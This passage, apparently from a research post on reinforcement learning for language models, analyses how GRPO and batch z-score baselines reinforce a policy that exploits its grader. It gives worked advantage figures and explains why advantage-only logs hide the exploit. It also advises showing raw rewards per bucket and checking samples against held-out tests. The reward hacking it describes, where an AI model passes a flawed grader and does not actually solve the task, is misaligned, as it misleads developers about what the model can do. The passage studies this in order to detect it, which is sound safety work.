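The first exploit scores so far above the baseline only because the honest attempts fail. If five of the other 15 responses had honestly passed the tests, the exploit would get +1.29, the same as each honest pass. Exploits therefore get the strongest reinforcement in the buckets where the policy is weakest. In graded tasks, using a running spread can reinforce them even more strongly. In a summarisation bucket with scores around 0.3 and a usual spread of 0.05, a first exploit that scores 1 would get about +13, or +5 after the clipping that Feng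 and colleagues use.

Under the batch z-score, the exploit still has an advantage of +0.77 when every response uses it. This doesn't strengthen the exploit on average, because no worse response is left to compare it with, but each step reinforces whichever version of the exploit the policy wrote.

The two baselines would also have different effects if the developers then repaired the grader. Every response in the bucket would score 0, so GRPO's advantages would stay at zero and wouldn't discourage the exploit until an honest attempt succeeded. The batch z-score would give every exploit an advantage of −0.77. The average effect of these updates would still be zero, but each step would push the policy away from the exploits it had just sampled, which might help it find a different approach.

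A developer who looks only at advantages could easily miss all of this. With the prompt mean as the baseline, the average advantage in the bucket is zero in every row of the table. The average size of GRPO's advantages goes from 0.48 to 1.00, back to 0.48 and then to 0, exactly as it would if the policy were learning the task without exploiting the grader. An advantage of zero on every response can mean that the policy has solved the task, is exploiting the grader or always fails.

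Training logs should therefore show each bucket's raw rewards next to its advantages. The raw mean distinguishes a bucket where everything fails from one where everything passes, and a sudden rise from 0.06 to 1.00 on hard problems is a reason to investigate. But honest solutions and exploits both score 1, so to tell them apart someone has to read a sample of the responses or run them against tests that the training grader doesn't use.
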